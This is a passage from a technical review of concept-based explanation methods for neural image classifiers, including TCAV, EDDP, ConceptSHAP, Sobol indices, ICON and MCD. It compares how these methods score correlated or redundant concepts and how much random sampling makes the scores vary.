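A CAV from a linear classifier is a decoding direction, but TCAV uses it as if it were an encoding direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm this does in trained networks. It compared CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier with a pattern-based CAV, which is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. When the label only records whether the concept is present, this equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* compute their vectors the same way.

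Changing a channel's units shows how a classifier can get a concept's direction wrong. If the channel's values become 1,000 times larger, the concept's true direction stretches by the same factor along that channel. An unpenalised logistic regression instead makes its weight for the channel 1,000 times smaller, because a small weight on large numbers gives the same predictions. The classifier separates the examples exactly as well as before, but its vector points in a different direction.

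To know the true direction in a real network, Pahde and colleagues needed images with and without a concept that were otherwise the same. They prepared three datasets:

- In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In a set of 12,611 hand X-rays for estimating children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups.
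- With FunnyBirds, a generator of cartoon birds, they made ten classes that each depend on a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts vary at random, so the network has to use the defining part.

They fine-tuned VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, ReXNet, EfficientNet and Vision Transformer models on these data. For each pair of images, they took the difference between the two activations as the true concept direction.

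In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine, the usual choice of classifier. The support vector machine's CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. This matches the toy example, where w is better for reading the concept and s is better for changing it. High accuracy doesn't ensure that a classifier's CAV is close to the true direction, since most of the classifiers for FunnyBirds concepts scored above 90% on new images.

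The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based CAV, because Pahde and colleagues define the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept, and the pattern-based CAV is an average of nearly the same thing. This definition is still sensible for sensitivity tests, which estimate what would happen if the concept were added to an image.

### The effect on sensitivity tests

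Pahde and colleagues first tried TCAV on a two-dimensional model whose output doesn't depend on the concept. They rotated the distractor and recomputed the CAVs each time. The pattern-based CAV always gave a sensitivity of zero. The sensitivity for the classifier's CAV changed with the distractor's angle, so the result depended on noise unrelated to the model's use of the concept.

FunnyBirds allowed the opposite check because the defining part must matter in that dataset. A correct TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance is also 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs fell short because of noise, as maps of sensitivity at each position show. For wings in VGG16, the classifier-based CAV produced negative noise across the image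 that outweighed the positive values on the wing, so the total had the wrong sign.

In ResNet18, however, every kind of CAV reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to poorly localised concepts, since the sensitivity was positive at all 49 positions. Linear heads offer a simpler explanation. If the activations come from the end of ResNet18's last block, only pooling and a weighted sum follow. The sensitivity map must then be uniform, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, as in ResNet-50, however accurate the vector is. The perfect result in ResNet18 would then not be evidence that its classifier-based CAVs are accurate.

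A further experiment doesn't rely on a definition of the true direction. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity along a CAV, so that they would stop using the timestamp or another shortcut, and then tested them on images that all contained it. These are the accuracies for VGG16 on the skin lesions:

| Vector used for the correction | Clean images | Images with timestamp |
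|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Best classifier-based CAV | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Pattern-based CAV | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The gap was much smaller in other cases. In ResNet50, the pattern-based CAV reached 0.71 and the best classifier 0.69. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the dataset, VGG16's accuracy was 0.79 with the pattern-based CAV and 0.78 with the best classifiers. How far a classifier's vector deviates from the concept's direction evidently depends on the network and the concept. Two overlapping concepts can therefore get different scores because distractors shift one vector more than the other, even if the network relies on both equally.

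### Learning the two directions as a pair

Pattern-based CAVs need labelled examples. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas learn both directions for each concept from unlabelled images. Their method, EDDP (encoding-decoding direction pairs), has four steps:

1. Learn a set of decoding directions, each with a threshold. Together they act as detectors that sort the activation vectors into clusters. The training favours solutions in which each position clearly belongs to only a few clusters.
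2. Drop the initial requirement that the decoding directions be perpendicular, and add penalties against clusters that are too large and positions that belong to too many.
3. Estimate each encoding direction from the covariance between the activations and the detector's readings, using only positions where the detector finds the concept. Including the other positions would distort the estimate, because concepts such as "car" and "tree" exclude each other and their amounts are therefore correlated.
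4. Train everything together, with a new penalty that pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts.

The method also uses the head to learn its directions. For each image, it moves the activations to a point where every detector is exactly at its threshold, feeds them to the head, and adjusts the directions to make the prediction as uncertain as possible. This assumes that if it is unclear which concepts are present, the class should be unclear too. In the last step, the activations may only move along the encoding directions, so those directions depend on the head. In contrast, PCA and NMF only minimize the error in reconstructing the activations.

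Doumanoglou and colleagues tested EDDP on artificial data with known directions. Each image had two positions, each with eight numbers built from three concepts, two distractors and a constant. Each of the three classes corresponded to a different pair of concepts. A network with average pooling and one linear layer was trained on the images and classified them with 96% accuracy. EDDP then found all three concepts, with an IoU of 1 for each detector, and its encoding directions aligned perfectly with the true ones.

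Without the penalty from step 4, the detectors still found the right positions, so the masks were as good as before. But the typical error in the amounts they measured rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the encoding directions, which are needed for scoring, became less accurate. A clean concept map therefore doesn't prove that the score next to it is right.

The artificial data follow exactly the model that EDDP assumes, so this is an easy test for EDDP. The older methods can't recover the true encoding directions, NMF because the directions contain negative numbers and PCA because they aren't perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues ruled these methods out on theoretical grounds without running them.

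Real networks have no known directions to compare against, so the researchers altered images to strengthen a detector's reading and tracked how the activations moved. For ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement.

### The same detector with two directions

A small experiment with chess pieces most closely resembles the toy example of w and s. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small CNN to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, after printing the word "rook" on half of the rook images. When they printed the word on every test image, the network classified them all as rooks and its accuracy fell from 93% to 34%.

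After EDDP found a detector for the watermark, the researchers changed the activations wherever it fired, without retraining the network. Subtracting along the encoding direction raised accuracy on the watermarked images to 65% and lowered it on clean images by one point. Subtracting along the decoding direction brought no improvement. Nine of ten random directions also brought none, and the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. The map of the watermark was the same in every case because the same detector located it. An analyst who measured importance with the decoding direction would have missed a concept that determined every prediction on the watermarked images.

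### Comparison with PCA and NMF

For the main comparison, Doumanoglou and colleagues used five networks and 63,000 images labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They learned the directions without the labels, then used the labels to name the detectors. The results below are for a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, with 448 directions per method. EDDP here is the version with all four steps.

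| Method | Active detectors per position | Precision | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| EDDP | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Precision is the share of a detector's positive results that carry the concept's label. Influence is the average strength of the RCAV score, which measures how consistently the class probability rises or falls after a step along each direction.

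In most of the networks, the concepts that people can name most reliably had the least consistent influence, though the differences in influence were often tiny. VGG16 was an exception, with 0.90 for EDDP and 0.87 for both other methods. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects many classes, while a pure concept affects only a few. RCAV ignores the size of each change, so a high value may also come from many small effects with the same sign. The comparison treats all images together, while methods such as ICE and CRAFT apply NMF to one class at a time, so the figures don't show how EDDP compares with them.

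### Contribution maps

With a pair of directions for each concept, the score can have a map of its own. For a network with average pooling and a linear head, the contribution of concept i at one position is

(q · sᵢ) × (amount of concept i − baseline amount)

The decoding direction measures the amount of the concept, which is positive above the detector's threshold and negative below it. The baseline comes from an artificial set of activations for which the network's prediction is highly uncertain. The coefficient q · sᵢ is the same for every image. Averaging over positions gives the concept's contribution to the logit.

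This formula corrects the removal score by separating the two roles of v. The concept map depends on the decoding direction and the coefficient depends on the encoding direction, so two concepts can have the same concept map but contribution maps of different strength or opposite sign. A concept's absence can also contribute, because the product is positive when the concept counts against a class and the image contains less of it than the baseline does.

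Doumanoglou and colleagues apply this to a photograph that ResNet18 correctly labelled as a baseball field. The logit was 19.7, the baseline's logit was close to zero, and the part that no concept explained was only 0.28. The largest positive contributions came from the concepts "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and from the absence of "train" and "forest road".

Two concepts in the image are both called "grass" but belong to different direction pairs. The labelling procedure gives each detector the name that fits it best, so several detectors can share a name. EDDP adds a correction for imperfectly learned directions, and this correction changed the sign of one grass concept's contribution but not the other's. The network has two directions that both fit the word "grass", so the two entries with different scores are not a mistake, though a user might suspect one.

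Such pairs don't necessarily highlight the same place. When Doumanoglou and colleagues merged all detectors with the same name, the share of labelled positions they found rose from 20% to 35%, so detectors with the same name often respond to different examples. The correction also calls for some caution because it reversed the sign for at least eight concepts in this image, including "train", whose absence is among the four largest contributions. Most of the affected concepts differed only slightly from the baseline before the correction.

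### Presence and contribution in a deepfake detector

Faces are useful for studying overlapping concepts because every image has the same few parts. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) applied EDDP to Xception, a CNN trained to tell real video frames from manipulated ones. They extracted 16 concepts from its 12th block and drew two maps for each. The presence map shows where the concept's detector fires, and the contribution map shows how the concept affects the prediction there. They named the concepts by comparing the presence maps with outlines of facial parts, and measured each concept's influence with RCAV, here on a scale from −1 to 1.

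Several concepts share a facial part but push the prediction in opposite directions. The presence maps of "real nose" and "fake nose" both overlap more with the nose than with any other part (IoUs of 0.19 and 0.15), but one concept pushes the prediction towards "real" and the other towards "fake".

The "real nose" and "fake nose" concepts seldom occur together. In the test set, "real nose" was active in 92% of real images and 5% of those made with the DeepFakes method, while "fake nose" was active in 1% of real images and 91% of DeepFakes images. The network seems to have one pattern for genuine noses and another for forged ones, which is unsurprising in a deepfake detector. The two concepts' opposite effects are therefore not conflicting scores within one explanation.

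A better candidate is "fake nose and mouth", which was active in 24% of real images. Since "real nose" was active in 92% of them, at least 15% of the real images must have contained both. The two concepts have opposite effects, and each overlaps with the nose more than with any other facial part. However, the percentages only count images in which a concept appears somewhere, so they don't show whether the two concepts cover the same pixels.

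In the same study, the concept "background" was active in every image, yet its RCAV scores were just −0.13 for "real" and 0.03 for "fake". Vanian and colleagues list it among four concepts with negligible effect. Another concept, which was unnamed, scored 0.98 for "real" although its detector never fired in any image. RCAV takes the same step whether or not the concept is present, so it can give a high score to a concept that plays no part in the predictions.

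To check that the concepts matter to the network, Vanian and colleagues replaced the concept amounts of one image with those of another and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The prediction then matched the second image in 87% of cases. This is less impressive than it looks because about 78% of the images are fake, so two images picked at random would have the same label about 66% of the time. In a separate test, they added or removed selected concepts in images that the network had misclassified, which corrected 99.8% of them. This shows that changing concepts can change the prediction, but it is easier to choose concepts that will do so than to predict the effect of a given concept.

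### When the head isn't linear

The product of two factors depends on the linear head. For other heads, the removal score is a sum over positions,

removal score = Σₚ (v · aₚ) × gₚ

where aₚ is the activation at position p and gₚ is the slope of the logit along v at that position, averaged over the path from the original activations to those without the concept. After average pooling and a weighted sum, gₚ is q · v divided by the number of positions, the same everywhere and in every image. With a non-linear head it can vary with the position, the image and whatever else is in the activations.

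In VGG16, a concept's position can affect its score because the classifier head has separate weights for each position on the feature grid. Two concepts with similar vectors and the same average map value can therefore get different scores if one is strongest in the middle of a dog's head and the other at its edge. The same concept can also get different scores in two photographs where its maps are identical, which could not happen with a fixed concept vector and a linear head applied after pooling.

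A concept's score can also depend on the other concepts present. Suppose that, at one position, the output is a₁ + a₂ − 3 if this is positive and zero otherwise, where a₁ and a₂ are the two channels. For the activation (2, 2), the output is 1. Removing the concept (1, 0) lowers the output to zero, and so does removing (0, 1), so each concept scores 1 and the two scores add up to twice the output. If the analyst removes one concept and then the other, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0, in either order. Multiplying the slope by the amount of the concept gives each a score of 2. With a linear head, all of these methods would give the same scores.

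Encoding and decoding directions are still distinct in this setting, but a concept's effect is no longer one fixed number q · s. Doumanoglou and colleagues derive their contribution maps only for a pooled linear head. Xception has two more convolutions with ReLUs between the 12th block and the pooling, so the contribution maps for the deepfake detector are best treated as approximations.

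## What happens to the scores when concepts are correlated or redundant?

Removing concepts one at a time gives misleading importance scores when one concept can stand in for another. Suppose the class score for "beagle" is min(1, a + b), where a is the amount of "floppy ears" in the image and b is the amount of "brown fur", so both concepts raise the score up to a maximum of 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, removing the ears lowers the score by 0.6, because the fur still contributes 0.4. Removing the fur doesn't change the score, because the ears alone bring it to 1. Removing both lowers it by 1, more than the two separate drops combined.

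When ears and fur are both fully present (a = b = 1), removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Removing one concept at a time therefore gives each an importance of zero, even though the network uses both. TCAV's derivative is also zero for each concept, because a tiny change in a or b leaves the score at 1.

With a linear head, each concept adds its own amount to the logit regardless of which others are present, so this effect doesn't occur in the logit, but it can occur in the probability. If each of two concepts adds 5 to the logit difference between two classes and nothing else contributes, the probability is 0.99995 with both concepts, 0.993 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing one concept therefore lowers the probability by less than 0.01, while removing both lowers it by about 0.5.

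### Averaging over combinations of concepts

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by adding the concepts one by one, recording how much each raises the score, and averaging over all possible orders. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the ears add 1 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.8. The fur adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.2.

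Total Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis. Here the analyst multiplies the amount of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how much the output varies. A concept's total index is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only concept i's multiplier varies) / (variance of the output when all multipliers vary)

The table compares these scores for the beagle example.

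| Score | Ears (a = 1, b = 0.4) | Fur (a = 1, b = 0.4) | Each concept (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when only this concept is removed | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score when only this concept is kept | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values add up to the class score in both cases. The Sobol indices add up to 1.02 and 1.2, because any variance that two concepts produce together counts towards both.

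Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied Shapley values to concepts under the name ConceptSHAP. Their method doesn't divide up the class score of one image. It divides up a completeness score, which measures how well a set of concepts preserves the network's accuracy over a whole dataset. To compute it, they keep only the concepts' inner products with the activations at each position, set small values to zero, and train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations for the head. The completeness score is

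η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

Writing m for the number of concepts and S for any set of concepts that leaves out concept i, the ConceptSHAP score is

sᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

The factor in front is the fraction of concept orderings in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i. The scores always add up to the completeness of the full set, and two concepts that add the same amount to every set get the same score.

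Yeh and colleagues use an extreme case to show why sets of concepts matter. Suppose m concepts are each present in half of the images, independently of one another, and the network's output depends on whether an odd number of them is present. If one concept is missing, the others predict the output no better than chance, so completeness falls from 1 to 0. Each concept therefore has a removal score of 1, and the scores add up to m. ConceptSHAP instead gives each concept 1/m.

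A score based on what a concept adds to other concepts can rank concepts differently from a score based on their direct effect on the prediction. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a CNN that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they appended phrases typical of the first concept, such as complaints about wasted time, the average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases typical of the second, milder negative concept only lowered it to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it picks up weakly negative reviews that the first misses.

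This averaging takes a lot of computation. Ten concepts form 1,024 different sets, which is manageable, but 53 concepts form about 9 quadrillion. The strict definition also requires training a separate network for each set to rebuild the activations. With more than a few dozen concepts, analysts have to estimate the scores from a sample of sets, which adds sampling error to the difference between any two concepts' scores.

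Fel and colleagues chose total Sobol indices for *CRAFT*, where the multipliers act on the amounts from the NMF factorisation. In tests on more than 100,000 images, the class score fell more steeply when they deleted concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score, and it also rose more steeply when they added concepts by Sobol index. These results depend only on the ranking, so they don't show whether a concept with twice the index matters twice as much.

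### What a duplicate does to the scores

Suppose an extraction method returns "floppy ears" twice, with identical vectors. ConceptSHAP must give both copies the same score, but the duplication can change how they rank against other concepts. If the ears contribute 1 to a score and the fur contributes 0.8, and the two contributions add up, the Shapley values are 1 and 0.8. With a second copy of the ears, the values become 0.5 for each copy and 0.8 for the fur, so the fur now ranks first even though the network hasn't changed.

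When concepts are redundant, duplicating one also lowers the scores of the others. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the fur contributes only if it is added before the ears. A second copy of the ears reduces the chance of this from one in two to one in three, so the fur's Shapley value drops from 0.2 to 0.13. The two copies of the ears get 0.43 each, or 0.87 together, compared with 0.8 for the single concept.

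Sobol indices understate the importance of a pattern when a factorisation splits it between near-copies. With a linear head, a concept that contributes cᵢ to the logit has the index cᵢ² / Σcⱼ², so two concepts with equal contributions each get 1/2. If the factorisation splits one of them into equal halves, each half gets 1/6 and the intact concept gets 2/3. The split concept's total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas Shapley values and coefficient deletion would leave it unchanged.

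When the split between near-copies is uneven, Sobol indices make the gap between them look much larger than coefficient deletion does. With average amounts of 0.7 and 0.1, as in the earlier example, the ratio of the scores is 49 for Sobol indices and 7 for coefficient deletion.

One remedy is to remove duplicate concepts before scoring, though this only catches those with nearly identical vectors. For a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts and dropped one of any two whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, which left 53. Two concepts with a similarity of 0.94 would both remain and still split the credit between them.

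### Concepts that tend to occur together

Redundancy depends on what the head does with two concepts in the same image. Correlation across images causes a separate problem, because it changes the concept vectors themselves. Take a pattern-based CAV, the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. Suppose half of the example images show floppy ears, and brown fur appears in 75% of the images with floppy ears but only 25% of those without. If s_ears and s_fur are the true encoding directions, the CAV for the ears is

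v_ears = s_ears + (0.75 − 0.25) s_fur = s_ears + 0.5 s_fur

With these proportions, the CAV for the fur is likewise s_fur + 0.5 s_ears. If the head responds to the fur with a slope of 4 and to the ears with a slope of 0, the measured sensitivities are 4 for the fur and 2 for the ears. The ears' score includes half of the fur's effect, which shrinks the gap between the two concepts from 4 to 2. Correlation can therefore hide a real difference in importance.

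Pattern-based CAVs are a worse choice than classifier-based ones in this example, although they did better in the tests by Pahde and colleagues. If the two true directions are perpendicular and there is no noise, a linear classifier trained to recognise the ears must give the fur no weight, so its vector points exactly along s_ears.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to repair pattern-based CAVs by making them perpendicular to one another. They train all the vectors together and minimise

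L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each vector close to its concept. In the second term, the rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities. This penalty is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular to each other. The constant α balances the two terms.

They tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18 with two datasets, CelebA and FunnyBirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled for 40 attributes, many of which occur together, such as beards and neckties. In the FunnyBirds cartoons, they paired each type of beak with one type of tail in 70% of images. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perpendicular and, on average, separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before.

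The average does not show the losses for individual concepts. In VGG16 on CelebA, the vector for "pale skin" became better at recognising its concept, but many others got worse, "young" most of all. Moderate values of α made the vectors perpendicular with little loss of accuracy, while large values reduced accuracy drastically.

Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 would use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. When they projected out the ordinary timestamp vector, the network did slightly better on images with timestamps but much worse on clean ones, because the projection also removed other information. It did well on both when they projected out the perpendicular vector instead. The ordinary vector's heatmap covered both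 the timestamp and the box, while the perpendicular vector's heatmap concentrated on the timestamp. Two concept maps may therefore overlap partly because their vectors are correlated, and separating the vectors can reduce the overlap as well as change the scores.

However, the true directions of two concepts need not be perpendicular. A network may represent two kinds of fur in similar ways because they are similar. If their directions are 20 degrees apart, making the vectors perpendicular turns each one 35 degrees away from the pattern it is supposed to represent, assuming both turn equally. Fel and colleagues raise a related objection to PCA in their 2023 paper. Activations from one class cluster in the last layers, so perpendicular vectors may describe them badly. Erogullari and colleagues measured recognition, heatmaps and the effects of changing a concept, but didn't check whether importance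 scores became more accurate.

### Dividing the variance that concepts share

*ICON decomposition*, published in August 2026 by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), leaves the correlations in place and sets a rule for who gets the credit. Its scores measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the class label. The method needs images with a label for every concept, and works as follows:

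1. Find a direction in activation space and a weighted combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. This technique is known as partial least squares.
2. Subtract what this pair explains and look for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association.
3. Within each pair, sort the concepts by weight. Give the top concept all the variance it can explain, and give each later concept only what it adds to those above it.
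4. Add up each concept's shares over all pairs, and report the rest of the variance as unexplained.

Step 3 is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because the data alone can't show which of two correlated concepts deserves the variance they share. A small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose two concepts, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9, and a one-dimensional layer varies either with A alone or with both equally. These are the shares of variance under four rules:

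| Rule | A only: share of A | A only: share of B | Both equally: share of A | Both equally: share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each concept by itself | 1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Count only what no other concept explains | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest concept first, as in ICON | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

ICON's rule is right if the layer depends only on A, in which case the Shapley value wrongly gives B 40% of the credit. If the layer depends on both concepts equally, the Shapley value is right and ICON's rule produces a 19-fold gap, with chance differences in the sample determining which concept scores higher. ICON's rule therefore suits the purpose Rane and colleagues designed it for, which is to find the main shortcut without raising false alarms. It is less suitable for judging whether one of two overlapping concepts matters more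 than the other.

The main test of ICON used small synthetic images, for which each concept's true importance could be calculated. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, but many of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15. The test measured each method's error across 90 trained CNNs, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. In two hidden layers, ICON's typical errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, counting only each concept's unique variance did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

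As the correlation of the irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear classifier gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while ICON's scores for them barely changed. This is strong evidence that ICON resists false alarms. But the 15 concepts that mattered were independent of one another, so the test didn't include two correlated concepts that both matter, which is the case where ICON's rule fails.

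Rane and colleagues also trained VGG16 on photographs of skin lesions, after adding a picture of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about zero to 43% as the networks came to rely on it. The researchers then took a network trained on images without the lens and tested it on images in which the lens was correlated with melanoma, at correlations from 0.30 to 0.94. The correct score for the lens was therefore zero. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear classifier's rose to as much as 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that was absent from the training images, the correct score was also zero, but the pattern-based CAV gave a score of about 9%.

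An experiment with brain scans gives some independent support. A CNN trained to recognise binge drinkers was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the CNN's output mainly to the person's sex, whereas linear classifiers also pointed to body mass index and several other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

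ICON uses labels for whole images, so it doesn't show where in an image a concept is. If two concepts occur in exactly the same images, ICON can't distinguish them, even if their concept maps are in different places.

### Scoring a subspace instead of a vector

If two vectors are so similar that any division of credit between them is arbitrary, the analyst can score them as a group. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of some vectors. The method clusters activation vectors so that each cluster lies close to one subspace, then uses PCA to find the main directions within each cluster. The part of the activation space that no concept covers forms one more subspace.

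Every average activation ā then breaks down in exactly one way into parts from the different subspaces, ā = ā₁ + ā₂ + …, provided that the subspaces are independent. For a linear head with class weights q, the score of concept l is q · āₗ, and the scores satisfy

q · ā₁ + q · ā₂ + … = logit − bias

This is MCD's completeness relation. It is exact because the sum includes the part the concepts don't cover, whereas the sum of NMF contributions leaves out the residual.

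A subspace has the same score whichever vectors span it, because choosing different vectors changes how much of each is needed to build āₗ, but not āₗ itself. In the earlier example with average activation (0.5, 0.5) and class weights (3, 0.1), the vectors (1, 0) for "floppy ears" and (0, 1) for "brown fur" contribute 1.5 and 0.05 to the logit. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 span the same plane and contribute 1.55 and 0. The plane's score is 1.55 with either pair.

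However, the score depends on the other subspaces unless they are all perpendicular. In the same example, suppose the explanation keeps "floppy ears" but replaces "brown fur" with "dog's head", whose vector is (1, 1)/√2. The activation lies exactly along "dog's head", so the ears now score 0 instead of 1.5, even though their vector and the network are the same. Grouping vectors removes the arbitrary choice inside a group, but the choice of groups still affects the scores.

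Making the subspaces perpendicular would solve this, but it has the same drawback as with single vectors. Vielhaben and colleagues compared several versions of MCD on a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. In both perpendicular versions, one of which was PCA, only one concept contributed noticeably to the prediction. On a photograph of a golden retriever, neither separated the dog's head from its fur, while the unrestricted version did. The perpendicular versions avoid conflicting scores for overlapping concepts largely by merging those concepts.

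Vielhaben and colleagues also measured the share of the class weights' squared length that a set of concepts covers. MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to cover half, while PCA needed 146.7. MCD's shorter list is easier to read, but its concepts had 44.2 dimensions each on average, or about 210 in total, which is more than PCA needed.

Such broad concepts can be hard for people to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) therefore changes how MCD finds concepts. The new version, HU-MCD, first cuts images into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. It passes each segment through the CNN with a mask that stops the surroundings from affecting the activations, except for a narrow band at the segment's edge. It then clusters the segments into subspaces and scores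 them as MCD does.

In a test of the concepts, 41 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, much the same task as Zhang and colleagues had used. Each participant answered five questions per method.

| Method | Correct answers | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.24% | 67.12% | 61.03% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 45.66% | 37.83% |
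| MCD | 31.22% | 50.34% | 38.43% |

Guessing would again give 20%. Participants found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but often couldn't tell which one was highlighted. Grobrügge and colleagues say this was because MCD's concepts for a class were very similar. Merging vectors into subspaces evidently doesn't prevent concepts from overlapping, since the subspaces can also be similar.

HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when the researchers covered image regions in order of importance, and at least as well as MCD when they revealed regions instead. Like ACE, HU-MCD assigns each segment to a single concept in these tests, so its explanation can't show conflicting scores within a segment, even if the network uses several patterns there.

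A subspace gets a single score, which can hide the difference between concepts that an analyst wants to find. If "floppy ears" contributes 1.5 to "beagle" and "brown fur" contributes 0.05, a subspace containing both scores 1.55. If the fur instead contributed −1.5, the subspace would score zero, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network uses neither concept.

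## How much of a difference comes from the method and not the network?

Keeping "floppy ears" and "brown fur" as separate concepts preserves the gap between their scores, including any part of it that doesn't come from the network. An analyst can get different scores from the same network by repeating the computation with other random photographs, in another layer or with other pictures of floppy ears. Researchers have mostly measured these effects for one concept at a time, which doesn't show how much the gap changes, because both scores could move by the same amount.

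### Noise from the random images

A CAV depends on the random images that the analyst contrasts with the concept images. To measure this dependence, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, held the concept images fixed and repeatedly drew N random images and computed the vector. They then calculated the variance of each entry of the vector across repetitions and added up these variances. They proved that for large N this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In experiments with N between 10 and 300, they found roughly the same rate for ResNet-50 and other image classifiers, and for models of text and tables. TCAV's directional derivative for a single image is a linear function of the vector, so its variance also shrinks at this rate.

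In most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same even as the concept vector became more stable. The score counts the images with a positive derivative, and some derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. These flips don't average out over a class, because all its images share one vector and many of them flip together.

The estimated derivative keeps changing sign indefinitely only for images whose true derivative is exactly zero. Suppose an image's true derivative is μ and the estimate from N random images scatters around it with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The estimate then has the right sign with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is 5% of σ, this probability is 69% with 100 random images, 84% with 400 and 99% with 2,500. At the sample sizes people normally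 use, the improvement can be too slow to notice.

The problem is worst with a linear head after pooling, where every image of a class has the same derivative. If that derivative is close to zero, the TCAV score switches between 0 and 1 from run to run. Two overlapping concepts that both have almost no effect can then get scores of 0 and 1, the largest possible difference.

### Average several runs, or put everything into one vector?

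Wenkmann and Garreau recommend stabilizing TCAV scores by splitting the random images into s groups, computing a vector and a score from each group, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average falls as 1/s. They recommend computing a single vector from all the images only when the analyst needs the vector itself, for example to remove a shortcut from a network.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) recommends a single vector for scores too. It can do so because it changes how the score is calculated. It replaces the usual count for a derivative S, which is 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise, with Φ(αS), which is 0.5 when S is zero and rises smoothly towards 1 as S increases. The constant α sets the steepness, and a very large α brings back the ordinary TCAV score.

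So the two recommendations apply to different questions. If the analyst wants to count signs, averaging is the way to reduce the variation caused by borderline images. But each of the s vectors is then computed from fewer images and is noisier, so it more often gives the wrong sign for images that aren't borderline. This pulls the average score of those images towards 0.5.

The table shows the results of applying Schnoor and colleagues' formulas to two images. Where the random images are split, they are split into five groups. The true derivative is zero for the neutral image and two standard errors above zero for the clear image, using the standard error for a single vector computed from all the images.

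| Score | Neutral image: mean | Neutral image: standard deviation | Clear image: mean | Clear image: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, sign only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Five vectors, signs averaged | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
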